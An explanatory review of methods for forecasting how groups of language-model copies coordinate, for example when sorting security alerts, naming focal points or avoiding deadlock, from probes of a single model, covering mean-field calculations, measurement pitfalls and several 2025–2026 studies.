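# Predicting how language models will coordinate in groups from prompts given to a single model

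## One model, many copies, and the prediction problem

A large language model is a program that continues text. With added software, it can work as an agent that receives a task, calls tools and exchanges messages with people or other programs. Because a model is a file, anyone who can run one copy can start many more, and developers have begun to make groups of copies work together. Researchers use tools from game theory and statistical physics to study how such groups coordinate. Much of their work is on how far they can predict a group's behaviour from that of a single copy.

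Suppose a company plans to run fifty copies of one model to monitor its computer network. Each copy reads alerts, escalates each one to a human or dismisses it, and can see what some of the other copies recently decided. Before launch, the developer can cheaply test one copy on the same alert as many times as she likes. In these tests, it dismisses the alert 39 times in 100. If the fifty copies worked without any contact, about twenty would dismiss it. Because they can see some of each other's decisions, a few early dismissals may lead to more, until nearly all fifty dismiss an alert that most would have escalated alone. Early escalations could spread in the same way. The developer can't tell from the 39% dismissal rate which of these will happen.

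### Questioning one copy

An offline probe is a prompt that a researcher gives to a single model, with no other live agent present, to measure how the model tends to choose. The simplest kind doesn't mention other agents. It measures the model's isolated preference, which is the probability that it picks each option when it has no information about anyone else. For a person, this might be the side she walks on when the pavement is empty. "Preference" here refers only to frequency, not to wants. The prompt can also describe other agents, real or invented, for instance by stating that three of the last five partners dismissed the alert.

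An older meaning of "probe" in AI research is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. An offline probe needs only the answers, or at most the probabilities that the model assigns to them. It also differs from a capability benchmark, which scores answers against a key, because many offline probes have no right answer. When two options are equally good, the useful result is how often the model picks each one, for example 70 per cent of the time for one of them.

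*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Gradient Institute, lists what a full simulation contains: an environment that reacts to the agents, a running instance of every agent with its own instructions and tools, the channels that carry their messages, and the guardrails around them. A trial run, which is a short run of a real group to collect data before deployment, also needs live agents. An offline probe needs none of this, so it takes much less work, but it can easily leave out something that matters.

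### From one agent's answers to a group

The simplest setting for prediction is a coordination game, in which agents gain by making the same choice. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone picks the same side. In the opposite kind of game, agents gain by choosing differently, like two guests who don't want to bring the same dish.

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, put a coordination game to agents that ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and that sorted security alerts in pairs. The prompt promised 100 points for matching the partner's action and took away 50 for differing:

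| | Partner escalates | Partner dismisses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent escalates** | 100 each | −50 each |
| **Agent dismisses** | −50 each | 100 each |

The points exist only as words in the prompt. They make agreement attractive without favouring either action, so an analyst who knows only the table cannot tell where a group will end up. The collective outcome is where the group ends up, such as the option everyone agrees on. In a theatre, it would be whether the whole audience ends up standing after the play.

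To get further, the analyst needs the response function: the probability of each choice as a function of what an agent is told that the others did. A member of the audience has one too, since she is more likely to stand when half the row is standing than when nobody is. In the alert experiment each agent carried a memory of its last five encounters, so a short table can hold an averaged response function. For one borderline alert, in which a minor log record is missing, Magistrali and Shani obtained these values:

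| Dismissals among the last five partners | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent dismisses | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.266 | 0.347 | 0.490 | 0.661 |

The values came from the logs of live groups. An offline probe would fill in the same table by prompting a single agent with invented histories.

If every agent runs the same model under the same instructions, the group is a homogeneous population, and one table serves for all its members. A familiar counterpart is a city full of drivers who use the same navigation app and turn into the same side street at the same moment. A mean-field calculation then replaces the particular partners that an agent meets by the average state of the group, much as a commuter plans around the usual traffic and ignores individual cars. Let *m* be the share of decisions that are dismissals, and *g*(*d*) the table's entry for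 *d* remembered dismissals. If each of the five remembered partners dismissed with probability *m*, independently of the others, the group's next dismissal rate is

$$F(m)=\sum_{d=0}^{5}\binom{5}{d}\,m^{d}(1-m)^{5-d}\,g(d).$$

An isolated agent dismissed this alert with probability 0.39, as in the opening example. Putting 0.39 into the formula with the six values above gives 0.29. Putting 0.29 back in gives 0.26, and the sequence settles just below 0.25. Starting from 0.60 gives 0.38, then 0.28, and settles at the same value. This value is a fixed point, meaning that the formula returns it unchanged, so a group in this state stays there. The noise in a busy restaurant holds steady in a similar way, because each diner speaks just loudly enough to be heard over the others.

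A fixed point is stable if small disturbances die out, which here requires the curve *F* to have a slope between −1 and 1 at that point. Magistrali and Shani bound the slope by five times the largest jump between neighbouring entries in the table, which comes to 0.856. Since this is below one, the calculation allows only one fixed point for this alert. However, the bound depends on the table's last entry, which is based on only eleven logged decisions.

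Other groups have several fixed points. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, derived mean-field equations for agents that choose between two words. For most combinations of model and word pair, one or both of the two uniform states were stable. When both are stable, the result depends on where the group starts and, in small groups, also on chance. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes networks of models in the same terms. Each stable fixed point is a consensus, and an unstable one between them is the tipping point where the group switches from one consensus to the other.

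The live groups of twelve dismissed the alert with the missing record at a rate of about 0.26, close to the calculated value. A second alert differed only in that the missing record had arrived late and matched the rest. Alone, the model dismissed this second alert slightly less often than the first, with probability 0.345 against 0.388, and that gap depended on the order in which the prompt listed the two answers. Groups dismissed the second alert more often than the first, at a rate of about 0.54. Nobody could have predicted a difference of that size and direction from the model's preferences when alone.

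### Two steps that can fail separately

Every prediction of group behavior from a single copy of a model has two steps. The first measures how the model would act in the group, so the prompt must contain whatever the agent will respond to there. The second calculates the group outcome from that measurement, so its simplifications, such as treating partners as independent draws from an average, must introduce little error. Either step can fail on its own, and comparing the forecast with a live group does not show which one did.

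Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, designed an experiment that separates errors in the probe from errors in the calculation. They placed 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small model, on an artificial social network. Each agent's prompt said how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and the agent answered whether it would share the post too. The researchers probed the model offline to measure its response function, the probability of sharing given that number. They then determined how far each post would spread using three methods: live agents, a simulation that replaced every model query with a random draw from the measured probabilities, and mean-field equations. The live agents and the simulation differ only in the source of the decisions, so a gap between their results suggests an error in the probe,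 while a gap between the simulation and the equations suggests an error in the calculation.

When the response was measured separately for each number of contacts, the equations, simulation and live agents agreed closely, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier among live agents than predicted. Baumann and Starnini then averaged over the number of contacts, so the response depended only on the fraction that had shared. The equations still matched the simulation, but both now mispredicted the live agents, so the error came from the probe, not the calculation. For one post on a sparse network, averaging lowered the forecast by up to half of all agents, and the forecast missed a cascade that occurred in the live group.

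The calculation can also fail even if the probe is perfect. Baumann and Starnini use equations that assume an agent's contacts are rarely contacts of one another, and they warn that the equations are less accurate on clustered networks, where an agent's contacts are often connected.

Errors in the two steps can also cancel. Magistrali and Shani forecast the dismissal rate of groups of twelve that included two committed agents, which dismiss regardless of what the others do. The forecast missed by only 0.008. They broke down the error afterwards and found that the other agents dismissed more readily at a given memory count than the response function implied, which contributed +0.028. The memories also held a different mix of counts from the one the formula assumes, which contributed −0.021. For the alert with the missing record, under a short attack by six committed agents, the two parts were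 +0.21 and −0.14. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that either step is right, and each step needs to be tested separately.

Forecasts based on invented histories can fail where forecasts based on logs from a live group succeed. In the alert whose record arrived late, Magistrali and Shani also showed synthetic histories to a single agent and used its responses to forecast the group's behaviour. The forecast was 0.18 above the rate in live groups with no committed agents. They had simulated the twelve agents' meetings and memories directly, without the mean-field shortcut, so the error most likely lies in the measured response.

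### Why language models are unusual subjects

With people, the hard part is measuring how an individual responds to others. Someone asked the same question two hundred times will remember it, tire of it and start to wonder what the questioner wants. As Baumann and Starnini point out, outside small controlled experiments researchers have to infer these responses from observational data. People may also behave differently in a laboratory than elsewhere.

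A language model with no stored memory starts afresh at every query. Baumann and Starnini asked each question 200 times, which kept the standard error of every measured probability at or below 0.035. They could also change the number of contacts without changing any other word of the prompt. Such an agent relies only on its prompt, so the same prompt yields the same distribution of answers in a probe as in a group, provided that the model and its settings stay the same. This holds only for prompts that the researchers measured.

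An agent with 100 contacts may see any number from 1 to 100 of them share a post, and each case needs its own set of queries, so the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries per post to cover agents with up to 155 contacts. They could then forecast any network within that range without querying the model again. Their evidence comes from one model, one prompt and four posts, and their agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

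### Why safety researchers want such forecasts

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, object that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. One failure they describe is miscoordination, in which agents share a clear goal but cannot align their behaviour to reach it. Their example is two driving models, one trained on American rules for making way for an ambulance and the other on Indian rules. Each model followed a workable convention, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

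Copies of one model avoid that clash but bring a different danger. Hammond and colleagues argue that if many agents are built on a few similar models, they will share biases and weak points and may fail together, and that a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to harm across a network. They judge that simulating large populations of the most advanced agents would take too many resources, and they call for studies of how well tests match real deployments. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They add that agents tend to reinforce one another's errors, so agreement in a group can look like independent confirmation when it is not.

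In the Gradient Institute report, Reid and colleagues also object to offline probes. They argue that an agent's decisions depend on everything it has observed so far, so testing its responses to individual prompts cannot reveal how a group develops over many rounds. They recommend simulation as the main tool before deployment. The 2026 experiments resolve this objection only for agents whose relevant history fits into a prompt that researchers can vary systematically. If an agent remembers five partners, each of whom took one of two actions, there are 32 possible sequences, and researchers can test them all. With fifty partners there are about a quadrillion, which is too many to test individually.

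## How a model's tendencies are read from prompts

To fill in one entry of a response table, a researcher needs the probability that the model picks each option in response to a particular prompt. She can get these probabilities from the model's scores for the possible answers, or estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the model picks each one.

### Reading the scores

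A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software then draws the next token at random, with higher scores making a token more likely. If the prompt fixes the format so that the choice always comes at the same position, the researcher can read the scores at that position. Flint and colleagues, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, kept only the scores of the two permitted words and converted them with the softmax formula:

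$$P(i)=\frac{e^{w_i/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{w_j/T}}$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the score of word *i*, the sum runs over the permitted words, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores, so the word with the highest score is nearly always drawn.

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model puts 30% of its probability on dismissing an alert, 57% on escalating it and 13% on other tokens. Dividing 0.30 by the 0.87 on the two permitted answers gives a dismissal probability of 0.345. With two options, changing the temperature from 1 to *T* raises the odds to the power 1/*T*, so the same scores give 0.29 at temperature 0.7 and 0.04 at temperature 0.2. These figures don't show how much probability fell outside the permitted answers. A model that was 98% likely to refuse could still come out at 0.345, so the total probability on the permitted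 answers is worth recording too.

Labels often span several tokens. Magistrali and Shani called the two actions QUEUE and ARCHIVE in their prompt, and counted a fragment such as ARCH towards ARCHIVE if it had at least three letters. They had to leave out one version of Mistral 7B because it splits the labels in a way that breaks this rule.

A researcher who runs an open model on her own machine can see all the scores. The provider of a commercial model may return only the scores of the top few candidates, or none. A few can be enough. Magistrali and Shani used the top ten, and using twenty instead changed their probabilities by less than 0.00006. The researcher also has to know whether the returned scores already include the temperature, or she may apply it twice.

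### Counting answers

Repeated sampling needs only the text of each answer, so it works with any model that accepts queries. The queries must start afresh each time, and the provider must not change the model halfway through. If the true probability is *p* and the researcher counts the answers to *n* independent repeats, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured share and the true value, is

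$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For *p* = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.035 with 200 repeats and 0.11 with 20. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a model that splits evenly can easily give 6 or 14 dismissals out of 20, or anything from 86 to 114 out of 200.

Detecting a small difference between prompts takes many repeats. Suppose one prompt has a true probability of 0.50 and another 0.55. With 200 repeats of each, the standard error of the difference is 0.05, as large as the difference itself, and a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference about one time in six. Detecting it four times in five takes about 1,560 repeats of each prompt. Comparing a single prompt with the fixed value 0.50 takes only about 780 repeats.

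Token scores have no sampling error for a given prompt, which helps most when the required precision is high. Flint and colleagues called a model neutral between two words only if its probabilities lay within a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.005 from an even split. This distance measures how far apart two distributions are, and the limit allows a deviation of roughly 0.007 from one half. Counting answers instead would take about 20,000 repeats to bring the standard error down to half that deviation. Rare answers also take many repeats to measure by counting. For one alert that a written rule forbade dismissing, Magistrali and Shani read a dismissal probability below 0.002. Establishing that limit by counting, with 95% confidence, would take about 1,500 repeats without a single dismissal.

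Token scores and generated answers should agree when the answer comes first and the format is fixed. Flint and colleagues checked this with Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, on all 64 possible histories of three rounds in their word game. For each history, they compared the token scores with 1,000 generated answers. The two differed at the 5% level in four of the 64 histories, and chance alone would produce about three.

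Some answers fit none of the options, and how researchers handle them affects the estimate. When Mistral 7B did not take a position on a post, Baumann and Starnini repeated the query, and after five such replies they drew yes or no at random. This avoids favouring either answer, but it moves the estimate towards one half. If a tenth of decisions ended in a random draw and the model answered yes in 90% of the others, the measured probability of yes would be 0.86 instead of 0.9.

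### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. The probability of answer *a* to prompt *x* is then an average over every reasoning text *r* that the model might write:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r).$$

When a model reasons before answering, the scores at the answer position give only the probability of each answer after the particular reasoning it happened to write. That reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the scores can be close to 0 or 1 even if a second run would have reached the opposite conclusion. To estimate the average across possible lines of reasoning, the researcher has to let the model reason many times and count the answers. Each query also takes more computation because the model writes more.

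Researchers who study groups have mostly avoided the problem by having the model answer first. Flint and colleagues asked for the answer before the reason, partly because written reasoning could introduce its own biases, although their prompt still tells the model to think step by step before deciding. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, asked nine models to choose between opposing opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels, after reading a list of what other agents supported. They switched reasoning off in the Qwen and Gemini models and set it to the minimum in GPT-5 mini. These measurements describe models that answer immediately, and there is little reason to assume that the same probabilities hold for deployed agents that reason first.

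Reading scores also separates a model's choice from its explanation. Magistrali and Shani drew each action from the measured probabilities, and the model separately wrote its own answer and a one-sentence reason. In the runs where agents could see each other's reasons, 27% of decisions came with a reason that supported the action that had not been drawn. The researchers discarded these reasons and had the model write new ones, but some decisions ended up without a reason.

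### Option order and label names

A model may favour an option because of its place in the list. Magistrali and Shani put the two borderline alerts, one with the missing log record and one with the late record, to Llama 3.1 8B in both orders. The dismissal probabilities at temperature 1 were:

| Order of the options | Record missing | Record arrived late | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation first | 0.402 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
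| Dismissal first | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0.000 |
| Average of both orders | 0.388 | 0.345 | 0.043 |

The late record strengthens the case for dismissal, but the model was not more likely to dismiss the alert with that record in either order. It was clearly less likely to do so when escalation came first, and equally likely to dismiss either alert, to three decimal places, when dismissal came first. A researcher who tried only one order would have reported either a real difference in judgment or none. To have an 80% chance of detecting the average gap of 0.043 by counting the model's answers, she would need about 2,000 repeats per alert.

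Magistrali and Shani averaged the two orders on the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). However, their groups always saw escalation first and ran at temperature 0.7. Converting the first row of the table to that temperature gives 0.36 and 0.25. These are the fairest isolated values to compare with the groups' dismissal rates, and they sharpen the contrast with the groups, which dismissed the second alert more often.

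Averaging over option orders can also produce a probability that describes no agent. For the alert with the missing record, reversing the options raised the probability that Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, chose dismissal from 0 to 1. The average is one half, but in a group where every prompt lists the options in the same order, all the agents would make the same choice. One half would be right only if the options were shuffled for each prompt, as they were at every interaction in the study by Flint and colleagues. The probe should therefore order the options the same way as the deployed agents' prompts.

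Label names can have a similar effect. When agents have to agree on one of two words, the researcher wants to measure the model's preference for each word. In the alert task, that preference is a confound, because a model might write ARCHIVE more readily than QUEUE regardless of the evidence. Researchers usually correct for this by swapping the meanings of the labels and averaging the results, or by using neutral letters. Magistrali and Shani used a single pair of labels throughout, so their isolated values may include a label effect of unknown size.

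### Wording

De Marzo and colleagues tested five versions of the introduction to their prompt. The original announced a list of the other agents and their opinions. The second called these agents fellow assistants, the third presented the list as the result of a survey, the fourth placed the model in a group discussion, and the last kept only a bare instruction. The researchers tried each version on three models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini) with three pairs of opinions. This gave 45 curves showing how the probability that a model supports an opinion depends on the share of other agents who hold it. All 45 rose in the same S-shape.

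The curves differed in how strongly the model followed the majority and how far it leaned towards one side. De Marzo and colleagues point out that for some pairs of opinions these differences could change the forecast, giving a group two stable states under one wording and only one under another. The tendency to follow a majority therefore looks robust, but the forecast for a particular question may depend on the phrasing. The test was also fairly mild, because all five versions kept the same list format, the same names for the opinions and nearly the same closing instruction. Even the original prompt appears in two forms, with a list of "AI agents" in the paper's methods section and of "AI assistants" in its supplement.

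Repeating a single wording more times does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of wording. Suppose that reasonable rewordings shift a probability around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the researcher wants the average over such wordings. If she runs 1,000 queries on one wording, her standard error is about 0.052. If she splits them evenly across five wordings, it falls to about 0.027. When the deployed prompt is already fixed, she should use that exact prompt for every query.

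Such a test works only if the reworded prompt keeps its meaning, which can be hard to ensure. Two of the posts that Baumann and Starnini showed their agents were "Migration must be stopped" and "Migration must be limited". For most numbers of contacts, more of an agent's contacts had to share the first post before the agent was likely to share it. The posts differ by one word but make different claims, so this gap is not evidence of instability. In the alert task, the sentence about the missing record comes after the explanation of why the alert fired, while the sentence about its late arrival comes before that explanation. Some of the difference between the two alerts could therefore come from the position of the sentence.

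### Temperature and serving software

De Marzo and colleagues also measured their curves for two models at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and found hardly any change. For a fixed prompt, the softmax formula predicts a large change: odds of 2 to 1 at temperature 0.5 become 32 to 1 at temperature 0.1. The curves probably changed so little because the prompts varied. In the group runs, each query gave the other agents new random names and shuffled the list. If the measurements did this too, the answers could vary between queries even if each prompt had one nearly certain answer. Token scores from a single prompt would then be near 0 or 1, and only an average over many shuffled prompts would show how an agent tends to behave at a given majority.

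The software that runs a model also adds variation. Magistrali and Shani sent identical requests to vLLM, a popular program for serving models. With prefix caching on, a setting that saves time by reusing earlier computations, the dismissal probability for the same request differed by up to 0.040 between the first call and a repeat. The difference vanished with caching off. An error of 0.040 is larger than the standard error of 200 repeats. The researcher would miss it if she read each score only once, but she can detect it by repeating a few prompts. She should also run the probe and the group on the same software, or at least check that both return the same values.

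### Does the model understand the rules?

A model that has misread the game still gives an answer, and the answer doesn't reveal the mistake. Flint and colleagues therefore quizzed each of their four models about the prompt. They generated 100 random histories and asked about the rules (what a player earns when the two words differ), the sequence of events (what a player chose in a given round) and the totals. The share of correct answers was nearly always above 0.8 and mostly close to 1. The models did worst when they had to count how often a player had chosen a word. This matters for response functions, because a model that miscounts three dismissals as two will respond as if there had been two. As a precaution, the researchers listed the points from every round and the running score in the prompt.

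Such a quiz shows that the model can recall the rules when asked, but not that it applies them when choosing. A task with a known correct answer is a better test of that. Magistrali and Shani wrote two alerts under an explicit policy that forbade dismissal if any required record was missing. Llama 3.1 8B almost never dismissed the alert with a missing record and dismissed the fully documented one with a probability of about 0.97, regardless of the order of the options. The model can therefore follow a clear rule in this format, so its wavering on the borderline alerts is unlikely to come from confusion about what the two labels mean.

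### From one question to a full table

The number of prompts depends on how much of the agent's situation the researcher wants to vary. She can ask a single question that mentions no other agents, sweep over one variable, such as the number of past partners who dismissed the alert, or test the model in every situation that an agent could meet. The table compares the number of prompts needed when each situation has one prompt with a fixed option order. Testing both orders doubles every figure.

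| What the researcher measures | Situations (one token-score reading each) | Queries at 200 repeats each |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated preference on one alert | 1 | 200 |
| The same alert with an empty history, or with 0 to 5 dismissals among five partners | 7 | 1,400 |
| Every history of up to five rounds in a game with two words | 1,365 | 273,000 |
| Every number of sharing contacts, for agents with 1 to 155 contacts | 12,090 | 2,418,000 |

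The third row is the game of Flint and colleagues. The agent and its partner each chose one of two words, so each remembered round has four possible records, and there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible histories of zero to five rounds. Flint and colleagues computed the probabilities for all of these once and stored them for simulated agents to look up. The last row is the sharing experiment of Baumann and Starnini, who counted answers. They skipped eight of the possible numbers of contacts, so their actual total was somewhat lower.

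A sweep needs few prompts because it assumes that the other details make no difference. Two dismissals among five partners can be arranged in ten ways, and a model might give more weight to the most recent ones. The seven-prompt sweep tests only one arrangement for each count. In their single-agent probes, Magistrali and Shani also varied the positions of the dismissals and the agent's own past actions, which takes many more prompts. A full table avoids the assumption, but about 68 of its 1,365 entries will lie outside their 95% margins through sampling error alone, so a single odd entry is weak evidence of a real tendency.

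It also makes sense to ask a few single questions before running a sweep. Magistrali and Shani put their six alerts, ordered from suspicious to harmless, to two Qwen2.5 models. Both models dismissed the first two alerts with a probability of about 0 and the other four with a probability of about 1, whichever order the options were listed in. Answers this extreme have almost no variation to use in estimating a response function, and repeating the questions would not add any. Other agents might still sway these models, but a researcher would need different alerts to find out.

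## Matching and spreading out without communication

A group is easiest to forecast when every copy of the model chooses once, at the same time, without seeing or talking to the others. Because no copy can react to another, the researcher needs only the probability that a copy picks each option under the prompt it will receive, not a response function. If the copies also draw their answers independently, she can use these probabilities to calculate the probability of any group outcome.

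### The sum-of-squares rule

Suppose one copy picks option A with probability 0.8 and options B and C with probability 0.1 each. Two copies both pick A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, both pick B with probability 0.01 and both pick C with probability 0.01. They match with probability 0.66. For any set of options with probabilities *p*ₖ,

$$P(\text{match})=\sum_k p_k^2.$$

For a larger group, the exponent becomes the number of copies, so three copies all agree with probability 0.514.

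Sometimes the copies should spread out, for instance so that three of them cover three different tasks. One copy then has to take A, another B and the third C. Each way of assigning the copies to the options has probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008, and there are six ways, so the copies all differ with probability 0.048. If the model chose uniformly, the figure would be 6/27, or 0.222. No other shared distribution does better, as Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, show. They prove that *N* copies choosing among *K* options all differ with probability at most

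$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right).$$

For ten copies and ten tasks, this limit is about 0.0004. Matching has no such limit, because copies that always pick the same option always match.

Temperature moves the two probabilities in opposite directions. Applying the softmax formula to the same example gives:

| Temperature | Probabilities of A, B and C | Two copies match | Three copies all differ |
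|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.970, 0.015, 0.015 | 0.941 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.586, 0.207, 0.207 | 0.429 | 0.151 |
| Uniform choice | 0.333 each | 0.333 | 0.222 |

At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring option, so copies with identical prompts all pick A. They always match and never separate, except that small numerical differences in the serving software can change which option scores highest when two are nearly tied. At any other temperature, the rule holds only if the copies sample independently, which they would not do if, for example, they all ran with the same random seed.

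If two agents receive different prompts, the researcher can find the probability that they match by multiplying their probabilities for each option and adding up the products. Suppose a line about roles leads one copy to favour A with probability 0.8 and the other to favour B with probability 0.8, with 0.1 on each of the two remaining options. They match with probability 0.17, compared with 0.66 if both favoured A. Prompts that send each copy to a different option with certainty would remove collisions, which no temperature setting can do.

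### Focal points

Two people who cannot talk each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time. People do much better because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points, which stand out to everyone for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

Researchers measure matching with the coordination index, the share of pairs in a sample that gave the same answer. If *m*ⱼ of *n* answers name option *j*, the index is

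$$CI=\sum_j\frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Ten answers that split 8, 1 and 1 give an index of 56/90, or 0.62. Summing the squared shares would give 0.66, which is slightly too high because it counts each answer as matching itself. Multiplying the index by the number of options normalises it, so that uniform random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement on one of five options scores 5.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, used this measure to compare more than 20 models with people. They took 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and put each one to a model 90 times, under three instructions. "Pick" awarded the points shown next to the chosen option, whatever anyone else did. "Guess" asked the model to guess what another language model would choose. "Coordinate" awarded points to both players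 only if they chose the same option. The normalised scores were:

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam questions: people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam questions: Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam questions: Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham questions: people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham questions: Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
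| Nottingham questions: Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The models matched far more often than people even when matching wasn't rewarded. People gained much more from the instruction to coordinate, and on the Nottingham questions they overtook the Qwen models. The Llama and Qwen rows each pool models from one family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions, so some of the models' success comes from being alike.

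One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. When people had to guess or coordinate, most chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first. The researchers pooled answers from three different orders, so this counted as a failure to match. When the prompt recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, nearly every answer was Ontario, the only Canadian province. The models' score on "guess" then rose to 4.75 out of 5, compared with 2.77 for people. Copies that agree on Ontario would still not match a person who chose Florida.

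Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning didn't clearly improve matching. When the model reasoned at greater length, it often ended up choosing the first option in the list.

### The probe needs the agents' own instruction

The difference between "pick" and "coordinate" matters for anyone who wants to forecast a group. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured it with open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. They recruited 301 people and split them into three conditions. One group only had to give a valid answer, one could earn a bonus by matching another participant, and one could earn it by differing. The researchers put the same 12 questions to 16 models, 50 times per condition, with the reward described in the prompt.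 The table shows how often two answers agreed, averaged over the questions:

| | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model, average of 16 | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models, average | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 79% | 26% |
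| Two copies of Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Ballestero and colleagues call the agreement in the first column "primary monoculture" and the change caused by a reward "strategic monoculture". Models with high agreement in the first column tended to have high agreement in the other two, so a neutral probe is somewhat informative, but it can be badly misleading about a single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both changed their answers with the reward, but Claude Sonnet 4 matched its copies less often when the prompt asked it to match. Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to either reward.

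A neutral probe can also miss which option a group will settle on. When the models were asked simply for a positive number, 5.8% of their answers were 1, and three other numbers were more common. When the prompt rewarded matching, 78.8% of the answers were 1. Squaring these shares gives the chance that two answers drawn from the whole pool are both 1, which rises from 0.3% to 62%.

These shifts are another reason to probe with the agents' exact prompt, including the parts that look harmless. In this experiment, both reward prompts also told the models to think thoroughly before answering, while the neutral prompt did not, so the rewards may not account for the whole change. When the probe uses the same prompt as the agents, there is almost nothing left to forecast in a one-shot game without communication. Ballestero and colleagues queried each model separately and compared the answers afterwards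 instead of running two agents together, which would have given the same result.

The probe should also include information about the partner. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents a profession and asked both to choose the same word from a list of four. Two of the words each suited one of the professions, a third was loosely related to both, and the fourth was a common word unrelated to either. When both agents knew both professions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the word related to both in nearly every game. When neither knew the other's profession, the sensible choice was the unrelated word, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled to find it unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. Most of the 14 models failed in this condition because at least one agent chose the word that suited its own profession.

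### When copies need to differ

The models in the monoculture experiment had alternatives available. When Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time, compared with 27% when the prompt simply rewarded differing answers. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made little difference on average, although models without a reasoning stage then gave differing answers more often.

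Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, tested separation with a classic puzzle from computer science, the dining philosophers. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all of them pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat and nobody has a reason to let go. This is a deadlock. At each step the agents all chose at once whether to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release or wait. The researchers also counted a run as deadlocked if it hit the limit of 30 steps before everyone had eaten enough. For one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the wording of the prompt moved the result from one extreme to the other:

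| Prompt | Runs | Deadlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the actions but states no goal | 20 | 100% |
| States the goal (default) | 30 | 90% |
| Also asks the agent to reason about what the others will do | 20 | 5% |
| Also asks the agent to vary when it grabs | 20 | 0% |
| Also tells even-numbered seats to grab right first and odd-numbered seats left first | 20 | 0% |

Zero deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. The last prompt works like the role line in the earlier example, since agents in different seats follow different instructions. The group also ate more than twice as often with this prompt as with the one that varied the timing.

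Under the default prompt, all five models that Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested deadlocked more often than agents that acted at random. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, against 13% for random agents. GPT-5.2's gap could be chance. The paper concludes that the rules around the agents determine the outcome, not the model's ability. This conclusion is too strong, because the models' deadlock rates differed widely under identical rules, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested with all five prompts.

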